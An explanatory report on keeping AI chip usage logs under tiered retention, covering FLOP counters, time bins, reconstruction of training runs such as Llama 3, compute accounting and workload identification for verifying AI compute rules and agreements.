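# Keeping AI chip usage logs: detailed records for a short time, compute totals for years

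## What AI chip logs record and how tiered retention works

An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a data-center processor built for training or running AI models. It can log how much arithmetic it has done, when it did it, and how heavily its parts were used. The log may be a single running total, a series of readings or a list of events. Under tiered retention, whoever holds the log keeps coarse cumulative totals for years but deletes the detailed, time-stamped history after a short period. Years later, an investigator (a regulator, auditor or treaty inspector) can still check how much computing a company did, but can't see what its machines were doing at a particular time.

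Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Nearly all the work of training a model consists of these operations.

### Why count FLOP

Lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the government revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys these rules from an engineering perspective and notes that they rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction it covers has an independent technical means of checking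 them.

Proposed international agreements would need more than that, because the parties would not trust each other's claims. Ansari lists several proposals, including an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate (the IAEA) and a "pause button" that works by capping FLOP. They assume that one state could trust a meter inside another state's data center.

Chip owners may want logs too, because a cloud company accused of hosting a secret training run could use them to clear itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) discusses this motive alongside the regulator's, and warns that some versions of the same mechanisms would permit far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips.

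### The reference cluster

The reference cluster is a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Each chip runs at 40% of its peak, since chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The size is realistic, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. The cluster's combined peak is 10^20 FLOP per second, the threshold above which Executive Order 14110 required cloud hosts to report a cluster if its network was fast enough.

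Now let the owner set aside a quarter of the chips for one large training run of 10^26 FLOP, the old American reporting threshold:

25,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

In those 116 days, the other 75,000 chips do 3 × 10^26 FLOP of other work. A meter that only totals compute for the whole cluster therefore records 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of it from the run.

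### From a lifetime total to a copy of memory

The coarsest possible record is one number per chip, the total computation it has ever done. O'Gara and colleagues propose storing it in a monotonic counter, a component whose value can never fall and is kept when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so the chip cannot save the total every time it changes, which is hundreds of trillions of times a second. They suggest saving it at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with just enough charge to write the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could keep the stored total from ever rising by cutting the power shortly before each save.

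Logs can record the total in units other than FLOP. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) prefers clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip, because they come closest to hours of use. In his design, the chip counts cycles against a licensed allowance and checks for a new licence when the allowance runs out. Cycles are simple to regulate, but they accumulate whether or not the arithmetic units are busy, so converting a reference chip's cycles into FLOP at peak speed would overstate its work by a factor of 2.5.

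The next type of record is a total per day or per hour. A chip, or software beside it, reads the running total at fixed times and subtracts each reading from the next; the interval between readings is the time bin. Cloud companies already keep similar records. Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers record the hours a customer's chips are in use because they bill for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for converting such records into FLOP: peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips. Utilization is the only factor that is hard to establish. For the example run, the same billing records give 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP if utilization is assumed to be 30%, which is below the threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP if it is assumed to be 50%, which is above it. A meter that counts operations directly would remove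 the need for this estimate.

What does a total leave out? Consider a single reference chip over ten days, with three different owners in mind.

| What the chip does | Total after ten days (FLOP) | Daily totals | Hourly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a break for five days, then idles for five | 1.73 × 10^20 | Five of 3.46 × 10^19, then five of zero | 120 of 1.44 × 10^18, then 120 of zero |
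| Runs from midnight to noon every day | 1.73 × 10^20 | Ten of 1.73 × 10^19 | Twelve of 1.44 × 10^18, then twelve of zero, every day |
| Runs every other hour | 1.73 × 10^20 | Ten of 1.73 × 10^19 | 1.44 × 10^18 and zero in turn |

The lifetime total is the same for all three chips. Daily totals distinguish the chip with the five-day burst from the other two, and hourly totals distinguish the chip that runs for half of each day from the one that switches on and off. A total doesn't show what happened within the period it covers. The whole reference cluster, for example, performs about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, but the total would be the same if the owner had spent the year answering chatbot queries and trained nothing.

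Counters that software reads every second or so give a finer-grained record, and because they usually come in sets, they also provide evidence about what the chip was doing, whereas a FLOP total is evidence only of how much computation it did. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, and traffic on its links to other chips and to the host computer, and it measures its power draw. Traffic between chips is associated with training or running a model across many of them, as a table in O'Gara and colleagues shows, and traffic to the host is associated with loading data and saving copies of a partly trained model. Inferring the chip's activity from these signals is called workload identification.

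The electrical waveform is even more detailed. It records the current or voltage at a chip, sampled thousands of times a second or faster, and attackers have extracted secrets from the waveforms of other processors. The most detailed logs are copies of the chip's memory, which can contain pieces of the model itself, the thing its owner most wants to protect.

### Keeping the totals and deleting the detail

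The tiered proposal divides this range into two tiers. The coarse tier holds cumulative totals, per chip or per cluster, for years. The fine tier holds time-binned readings for a short time. Before deleting the fine readings, the keeper summarizes them over a longer bin, a step called a roll-up, so that the long-lived totals include the usage they recorded. As the table shows, hourly figures can be added up into a daily figure but not recovered from it, so the roll-up has to happen before the deletion.

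Storage is one of three considerations that affect where to divide the tiers and how long to keep each one. Keeping one lifetime total per chip in the reference cluster means storing 100,000 numbers, while reading one metric per chip every second produces 8.64 billion numbers a day, and real monitoring software reads dozens of metrics. Operators can pay for more storage, up to a point.

Money does less to address the risk of exposure. A detailed history can reveal a developer's methods and the size and timing of its projects to a regulator and to anyone who steals the regulator's files. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that leaks, or even the fear of leaks, could push developers to race one another and take less care over safety. They have no measurements to support this argument, but a company deciding whether to accept a meter will reason in the same way. Their list of those worried about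 exposure includes governments and armed forces, whose own AI work would presumably run on chips with the same meters.

Investigators have reason to want records kept longer, but how much they lose when detailed records are deleted depends on the question. Compute totals can largely settle, even a decade later, whether a company used more than 10^26 FLOP in a given year. Finding out whether it did so in one training run or a thousand small jobs requires the detailed records, which are kept only for a short time. Tiered retention therefore relies on suspicion arising early, or on someone ordering a hold (a stop on deletion) in time. Someone who expects most violations to come to light through whistleblowers years later should favor it much less than someone who expects routine quarterly audits.

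### Who has proposed what

Efforts to measure AI compute properly predate the laws that depend on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that one or more AI labs account for the computing power of a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. This accounting was to be voluntary and didn't require anyone to trust a chip.

Later work moved the measurement towards the hardware. In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips save snapshots of a model's weights (its learned numbers) during training, so that inspectors could compare them with the developer's account of the run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that much of the data cloud providers already collect could be used for what they call compute accounting. That same year, Kulp and colleagues at RAND listed the quantities a chip could meter, from joules to bytes, and Petrie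 argued for metering clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues then combined a secure meter that counts, a monotonic counter that preserves the total, and a signature on that total made with a private key that never leaves the chip. An investigator with the matching public key can then confirm which chip produced the figure.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes an administrative scheme that comes close to a coarse tier of compute totals. Cloud providers would add up the FLOP of every customer, check the sum against billed chip-hours, and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control office, or to accredited auditors.

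None of these authors proposes tiered retention. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a mechanism should disclose only narrowly specified data to as few people as possible. That is a good reason to delete detailed records, but neither their account of counters nor their discussion of privacy sets a retention period. No published schedule for AI chip logs appears to combine long retention for totals with short retention for everything finer, although the two ideas exist separately.

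### Meters on paper and software in the field

Most of the secure hardware in these proposals does not exist yet. Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Billing records are currently deployable. He rates on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and counts it among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most. The grades are based on published literature, so they would miss a prototype inside a chip company. He also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. If the industry had started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it some time between 2032 and 2034.

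His survey distinguishes three designs. Petrie's spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors; 10,000 of them would add about half a percent to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The blocks back one another up, but each is exposed on the chip's surface. Another design puts one "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. This is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters that chips already have. It is also the weakest, because chipmakers designed the counters for debugging and, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a user can reset them. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and the enclosed processor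 for rules between states. That seems sensible, and it means the first retention schedules will probably apply to logs from counters that the monitored users can access.

NVIDIA already runs a monitoring service of this sort, Fleet Intelligence, for large collections of its chips. It became generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and is meant to find overheated, faulty or idle hardware. The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each host machine, and it streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's documentation lists 55 recurring metrics, 52 for the AI chips and their links and three for the host's processor. They include power draw, temperature, memory use, traffic in each direction, and the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the units for matrix arithmetic) are active, with separate figures for different number formats.

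These metrics give an investigator a lot of data, but none of them is a FLOP total. An investigator could estimate FLOP by multiplying tensor-core activity by the chip's peak speed and by time, but an active core is not always fully loaded, and the documentation gives no sampling interval. The closest metric to a cumulative record of work is energy consumption, which resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver. The lifetime totals on the list, which only increase, count memory errors rather than computation.

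NVIDIA's *Settings* page lists a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change, including to a shorter one. Fleet Intelligence therefore has something like a fine tier that lasts one year, but no coarse tier that lasts longer. Under the default, the complete history of the example run would remain until about 249 days after the run ended. The system would then start deleting records from the run's first days, and none would remain a year after it ended.

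On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that rent out computing on NVIDIA's chips, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 chips. The timing was probably deliberate. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, was due before Congress the next day, and lawmakers were asking whether the company had done enough to keep its best processors from reaching China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) added that the starting date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusal were still unknown.

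The audits check where a chip is and whether it is the chip its owner claims. NVIDIA did not announce any audit of how much the chips compute, but the agent that reports location also collects usage metrics, so these would already be on file if a government wanted them. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs objected that the software was optional when NVIDIA first launched it, so a smuggler could decline to take part. The requirement removes that objection for one class of customer.

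Fleet Intelligence can usefully check that a chip's firmware is genuine, but it is not a tamper-resistant meter, because its agent runs on a host that the operator controls. A deceptive operator could leave out some machines, stop the agent for a week or tamper with the readings before they reach it. A secure meter of the kind O'Gara and colleagues describe would be out of the operator's reach, and nobody could reset it except under agreed conditions. Even then, a signature proves only which chip a number came from. If someone corrupts the count before the chip signs it, the investigator receives a false total with a valid signature.

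## Reconstructing the size and dates of a training run from stored totals

Suppose an investigator has accurate readings from every chip in a cluster, and the owner has declared no large training run, or one that looks too small. From hourly readings, the investigator can work out when a run started and ended, which chips took part and roughly how much compute it used, but can learn almost none of this from yearly totals.

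### From readings to a total

The reconstruction has six steps:

1. Collect the readings for every chip, in bins of equal width and on a common clock.
2. Group the chips that start, pause and stop together.
3. Find the first and last bins in which the group was working. These give the run's start and end.
4. Convert each reading to FLOP. Multiply the share of time the tensor cores were active by the chip's peak speed for the number format in use, then by the length of the bin.
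5. Add up the results for all the chips in the group, from the start of the run to its end.
6. Compare the sum with the work the owner declared.

For the example run, we assume the tensor cores are fully loaded whenever they are active, so 40% activity means 40% of peak speed. An hourly reading then converts to 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. The run uses 25,000 chips for 2,778 hours, which produces about 69 million readings that add up to 10^26 FLOP.

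Grouping works because the thousands of chips training a large model all work on the same step and exchange results before any of them starts the next. A single failed chip can force the whole job to restart, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 language models. Chips that answer chatbot queries don't depend on one another in this way, so if one server fails, the others keep running.

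Most of the error comes from converting recorded chip activity into a number of operations. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so an investigator who assumes the wrong format will be off by about a factor of two. If nobody recorded activity, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests estimating it from power consumption or using a default utilization.

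Repeated work is another source of error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish model FLOP, which count each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include repeats. Repeats are common because developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. A training step runs data forward through the model, then works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward part, so repeating the whole forward part adds a third to the count. A model that needed 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP would then be metered at 10^26. Developers usually publish model FLOP, while a meter counts hardware FLOP, so an investigator has to convert one into the other before comparing them. A law that sets a threshold also has to specify which count it uses.

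### What yearly totals leave open

The example run accounts for 8% of the reference cluster's yearly total. The same amount of compute could instead have been used for 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. The largest trial runs Meta used to plan Llama 3 were this size, so such experiments are an ordinary part of a developer's work.

Separate yearly totals for each chip help reconstruct a run only if the owner was careless or had spare capacity. A chip that took part in the run and then sat idle would have a total of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for the year, compared with 1.26 × 10^22 for a chip that worked all year, and 25,000 chips with the same low total would look unusual. But if the owner gave those chips other work for the remaining 249 days, their totals would match those of the other chips.

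Yearly totals are more useful for ruling out training runs than for reconstructing them. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster needs about 7,900 reference chips to do 10^26 FLOP in a year. If a smaller cluster's total is below 10^26 FLOP, it cannot have completed a run of that size within the year, whatever the chips were doing. This might be all an investigator needs to know about a small site.

### How bin width affects the estimate

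Even when the investigator has identified the right chips, the run probably began partway through one bin and ended partway through another. If the chips did other work before and after the run, those two bins also include compute from that work. Counting only the bins wholly inside the run gives a lower bound on its compute, and adding both boundary bins gives an upper bound. The bounds differ by two bins of compute at the run's rate.

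The boundary error is therefore at most 2w/T of the whole run, where w is the bin width and T is the run's duration. The example run lasts 10^7 seconds, so daily bins give a maximum error of 2 × 86,400 ÷ 10^7, or 1.7%. The last column of the table assumes that the owner used all 100,000 chips and finished in 29 days.

| Bin width | Two bins of the example run's compute (FLOP) | Maximum error, 25,000 chips for 116 days | Maximum error, 100,000 chips for 29 days |
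|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% | 7% |
| 1 week | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% | 48% |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% | More than the whole run |

These are worst cases. Counting half of each boundary bin halves the maximum error. If the chips were idle before and after the run, the boundary bins contain only the run's compute, so counting them in full gives no error.

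With 30-day bins, a run at this rate would have to reach about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP before an investigator could be sure it had passed 10^26, compared with 1.02 × 10^26 with daily bins. Going from daily to hourly bins removes less than two percentage points of error from the example run, which is small compared with the errors in the conversion. Estimating the size of a long run is therefore a poor reason to keep hourly readings. Better reasons are measuring short runs on many chips and identifying which chips a run used.

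### Testing the grouping step on Llama 3

Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 release, is a useful test because Meta published the number of chips, their speed and their interruptions. Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main stage of training. It used 8,192 H100s in one configuration and 16,384 in the others, and the chips ran at 38% to 43% of peak speed, close to the 40% assumed for the reference cluster.

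At 400 trillion FLOP per second each, 16,384 chips would need 67 days of uninterrupted work to use up the compute budget, or about 75 days if 10% of the time were lost. The real run would have taken longer because it used only 8,192 chips for part of the time. An investigator who expected a fixed set of chips might mistake the doubling for the start of a second run.

Wrong dates can cause a larger error in the compute total than wide bins. Meta's figures on interruptions cover 54 days, which the company describes as a snapshot of the training period. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, wrongly gives 54 days as the length of the whole run, on 16,384 chips. Calculating the compute from those two numbers and the published speed would give at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth too low.

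The job stopped 466 times in those 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of the stops for maintenance or changes to the job. The other 419 were unexpected, and faulty hardware caused most of them. Still, more than 90% of the time went into useful training. If interruptions caused all the lost time, the average loss was under 17 minutes per stop. The chips probably spent some of that time repeating work done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), so the stops themselves were even shorter.

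| Bin width | How the stops would appear |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Up to 17 consecutive readings near zero for an average stop |
| 1 hour | One reading lower by up to 28% |
| 1 day | Eight or nine stops, which together lower the reading by up to 10% |
| 1 week | About 60 stops, with the same combined effect of up to 10% |

Hourly bins look adequate for this run. If the stops fell at random, about 390 of the 1,296 hours would contain at least one, and the readings of all 16,384 chips would drop together in those hours. Unrelated jobs would be very unlikely to share the same few hundred low hours. Meta noticed that speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips, but this variation is too small to hide an average stop.

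Daily bins lose nearly all of this information, because almost every day contains several stops and the days look alike. The investigator could see only the beginning and end of the run and any unusually long outages. These might be enough to identify a group of 16,384 chips that switched from light use to heavy use on the same day, but they are much weaker evidence.

Smaller jobs stop less often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites Meta's records of more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips for an earlier model, OPT-175B, or roughly one every eight hours. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a similar average of 7.9 hours for a 1,024-chip job. At that rate, an investigator would still have about 90 shared stops to match over a month.

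Faster recovery is a bigger threat to the method. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 chips training usefully for 97% of a three-month period. If Meta had achieved 97% with the same number of stops, each stop would have lost about five minutes on average, lowering an hourly reading by only 8%. Developers have a commercial incentive to shorten stops further, and *TrainMover* describes software designed to do so. A schedule that relies on hourly bins to identify groups may need ten-minute bins within a few years.

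Ordinary events can also cause errors in the grouping. A power failure may stop every job in a building, so the investigator should give more weight to stops that affected some chips while their neighbors kept running. Operators replace failed servers with spares, so the chips in the group change. A dishonest owner could hide the pauses by running useless arithmetic on the waiting chips. This would conceal the group but add to the chips' totals, and the owner would then have to explain the extra compute.

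If the owner cooperates, scheduling records make the work much easier. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) used the logs of two clusters to recover when each job submitted for large training runs started and ended, and at which training steps. If a job starts at an earlier step than the run had already reached, the chips repeated the steps in between. This repetition explains part of the difference between the metered total and the compute the developer considers useful. An investigator can treat such records as the declared account and check them against the chips' readings.

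### Compute accounting

An investigator can also find the total compute a cluster's chips used, ask the owner to explain it, and check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term that earlier writers, including Heim and colleagues, used for estimating a single customer's consumption. In the newer sense, compute accounting can provide evidence that no secret training run took place, because declared and verified work that fills the cluster's capacity leaves no room for one.

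Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make the same argument in chip-hours. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that this last step is hard under most ways of classifying work. Baker and colleagues explain that compute suits this bookkeeping better than the other ingredients of AI because high-end chips are specialized and fill large buildings, whereas a dataset or an algorithm takes up very little space.

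The example run is 7.9% of the reference cluster's yearly output, so the owner's verified declarations must cover more than 92% of that total to rule out a hidden run of the same size within the year. For a cluster ten times as large, they would have to cover more than 99%. Owners of larger clusters must therefore account for a larger share of the total, unless the thresholds rise with cluster size.

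Baker and colleagues describe several ways of doing the sum with sensors outside the chips. The investigator can count the hours the chips were active and assume that declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

A declared run of 10^26 FLOP uses 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization but only 56 million at 50%. If the investigator assumes 50%, an honest owner who achieved 40% still has 14 million chip-hours to explain. But if the investigator accepts 40% and the owner secretly achieved 50%, the owner could use those 14 million hours for another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues would have the investigator assume high efficiency and, if necessary, help the owner reach it. This protects the investigator, but a developer may not want a rival state's engineers to work on its software.

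The investigator can instead estimate operations from power draw, but a given amount of energy yields more operations in some kinds of work than in others. Suppose one server's power readings fit either 100 units of work A or 200 of work B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner could do 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, then declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The declaration would match both sets of readings while reporting only half the work. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting declarations that assign work to servers this inefficiently. They also describe matching each declared job to an expected pattern of power or traffic, a form of workload identification.

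A cumulative FLOP total avoids much of this estimation because it already gives the number of operations. It also suits long storage, because the difference between two readings of a counter that only rises covers all the work done in between, even if nobody kept the intermediate readings. Keeping totals for years goes beyond what Baker and colleagues describe, but it fits their method and helps detect runs that span more than one year. An unexplained 5% of the reference cluster's output is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in one year, which is too little for the example run, but 1.26 × 10^26 over two years, which is enough. An investigator who discarded each year's accounts after checking them could miss a run hidden in the unexplained output of both years.

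Investigators have to compare the totals with the owner's declarations, which may be false. If an owner trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and declared the same amount as answering chatbot queries, the totals would still match. Baker and colleagues therefore pair accounting with checks on the declarations, such as rerunning random parts of a declared job on a computer that both sides trust. Once the evidence for those checks is gone, an investigator can still confirm the amount of computation but has to rely on the owner's account of what kind of work it was.

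*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which hardware produces the declarations. Enclosed guarantee processors, of the kind introduced earlier, would issue signed receipts for the work done. They could also combine receipts from many chips into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of compute. A company that runs scientific simulations could combine a month's receipts to prove that its chips did no AI work. The processors could also certify that a chip was idle or switched off, so that unused hours would not count as suspicious. The public statement would reveal very little, but the receipts behind it would have to record what data the chips processed and how, which is much more than a FLOP total contains.

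### Runs split across sites or months

A 5,000-chip site at the reference speed does about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so its yearly total rules out a local run of 10^26 FLOP. Two such sites together do 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is enough for that run. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which distant clusters work on one model, to make splitting a run between sites practical. Someone breaking an agreement would have good reason to split a run this way. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

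Logs from several sites could still reveal a shared run if the investigator collected them all and the sites' clocks agreed. This is harder when different companies own the sites, because a cloud customer can divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only a modest job. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a platform on which providers would share information, modelled on the arrangements banks use to detect fraud. Without such a platform, nobody would add up a customer's totals across providers, even if each provider reported them accurately.

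Splitting a run over time is simpler, because developers already train in stages. Llama 3 405B went through initial training, further training on long texts, and a final phase on selected data. It then went through six rounds of adjustment based on human preferences. An owner could save the model at the end of one stage, give the chips other work for a month, and describe the next stage as a new project. The readings would show two groups of chips at two times, with nothing to connect them.

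Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that ordinary accounting may miss this kind of deception. They propose attaching the history of the computation to the data. When one AI chip sent results to another, its guarantee processor would add a list of every chip that could have influenced them and the FLOP each had done. The receiving processor would merge the list with its own. A model's final weights would then carry a count of all the compute that could have contributed to them. For a million sources, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic of a large run.

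An owner could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's explanation for incoming data or a long delay before the chips could use it. In their example, the hardware stops any workload at 10^26 FLOP and delays unexplained data for three months, so reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This scheme deals with split runs far better than any set of stored totals could, but it needs a trusted device on the data path of every chip, which is very different from the counters available today.

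### Shared chips and reinforcement learning

When a chip is shared between jobs, its stored totals can be hard to interpret even if the owner isn't hiding anything. If a chip trains a model for 40 minutes and answers queries for 20, an hourly total combines the two. Shorter recording intervals reduce the problem, but not if the chip switches between jobs every few seconds. In that case, the investigator can divide the total only by using the owner's scheduling records.

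On a shared cluster, a single run can also be split across many jobs. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a new cluster. Every time an error interrupted the run, someone had to submit a new job by hand, and once other users had access to the cluster, new jobs had to wait for enough free machines. In an activity log, a run like this would have gaps of irregular length and might resume on different chips each time. An investigator would probably need the job records to reconstruct it.

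Reinforcement learning runs are even harder to reconstruct. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Much of the compute goes into generating text, often on separate chips that need less synchronization. Suppose the example run's 25,000 chips did the training while 50,000 others generated attempts at the same speed. An investigator looking for chips that stopped at the same time might find only the training chips and a total of 10^26 FLOP, when the whole project had used 3 × 10^26. Whether the compute used to generate text should count towards a threshold is a legal question, but the investigator needs both totals to be able to apply either answer.

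The flexHEG count may also omit work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning for training, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote. The count is sent along with data, so compute spent on discarded text can go unrecorded. A cumulative total on the chip does include that compute, because the meter registers every operation regardless of what happens to the result, but the total can't link the work to a particular model.

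### Totals per chip, per cluster or per job

A total for the whole cluster is the simplest to store and reveals the least, but it is hard to interpret when the cluster's chips change. If the operator removes 10,000 chips halfway through the year and adds 15,000 newer ones, the investigator can't tell whether a fall in the total reflects idle time, a sale or missing readings. A cluster total can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when the operator declares too much work on one set of chips and too little on another.

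Totals per chip avoid these problems. They stay with the chip when it moves to another building or owner, and anyone can add them up for whichever group of chips is relevant. They also prevent double counting. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a combined running figure, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a separate count for each chip, 2,000 and 1,000 add up to the correct total of 3,000.

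Neither kind of total identifies a training run. To identify one, the investigator needs totals per job, which normally depend on the owner's description of what counts as a job. A dishonest owner can divide a run into several jobs or give it a misleading name. Per-job totals are still useful because they commit the owner to an account that someone can check later.

It is probably best to keep per-chip totals for years as the measured record, along with a short entry for each declared job listing its start, its end, the chips it used and its FLOP on each chip. The investigator can calculate cluster totals from the per-chip totals. Apart from declared idle time and small overheads, the entries for each chip should add up to the rise in its counter over the same period. If they fall short, the chip did work that the owner hasn't declared. Before anyone deletes the hourly readings, the investigator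 should also run the six-step reconstruction and compare the groups it finds with the job entries, because nobody can tell later from yearly totals that two declared jobs were really one.

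## Telling training from other work in stored records

A FLOP total can't separate training from other work. To tell them apart, an investigator also needs a record of how the chips did the work. Three studies from 2026 tested how detailed that record has to be. None is about retention, but together they tried different sampling rates and recording lengths, and one recorded the same work on several days.

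Training repeats a cycle that shows up as regular dips in the current a chip draws. After each forward and backward pass, the chip changes the model's weights. This step, called the optimizer update, mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. Inference, which means running a finished model, has only the forward pass. In its prefill phase the chip reads a prompt, and in its decode phase it generates the answer piece by piece. Prefill is harder than decode to tell apart from training, because prefill and training both keep the arithmetic units busy.

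Storing each chip's total memory traffic in the coarse tier, alongside its total FLOP, would not solve the problem. Dividing FLOP by bytes of memory traffic gives the arithmetic intensity, which differs between many kinds of work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) checked this ratio for 286 workloads that were not training, and 101 (35%) fell within the range for training. They had picked difficult cases, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary data center, but an owner who serves long prompts all day could still have the same ratio as one who trains.

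### How often to take readings, and for how long

The studies differ in what they recorded and how fast.

| | On-chip counters | Supply current, sorted by a classifier | Supply current, compared with declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine types of NVIDIA chip, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 traces, 78 minutes in all | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
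| Sampling rate | One reading a second of each of nine signals | About 10 million samples a second | About 200,000 samples a second |
| Length of each window | 5 to 60 seconds in the main tests | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Main result | 98% of windows classified correctly | 97% of traces classified correctly, on unfamiliar models | All 188 scored episodes of undeclared training detected |

Rahman and Tajdari used counters that any recent NVIDIA chip reports without slowing down. The counters cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window of readings as training or other work. With 30-second windows, it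 recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15% with five seconds of readings and between 98.2% and 99.0% with 15 seconds to two minutes. The longer windows still held one reading a second, so a two-minute window contained 120 readings of each signal, and the classifier used how those readings rose, fell and repeated. Its accuracy on that window is not evidence that it would work with a single two-minute average.

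This result suggests a way to shrink the detailed records without averaging them. A keeper could save one 30-second window of readings from each hour, picked at random afterwards, and delete the rest. That would cut the volume by a factor of 120, and each window would still be long enough for the classifier to read. For a chip in the example run, which trained for 116 days, nearly every saved window should look like training. A chip that trained for only a few minutes a day might go undetected. Nobody appears to have tried this method, though it follows fairly directly from the measurements.

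Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electric current instead. They clamped a probe around the cables supplying an H200 so that the readings would not depend on software the operator controls. Of their 930 traces, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training. The other 250 came from non-AI programs and an idle chip. They tested the classifier only on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right for 55% of the traces.

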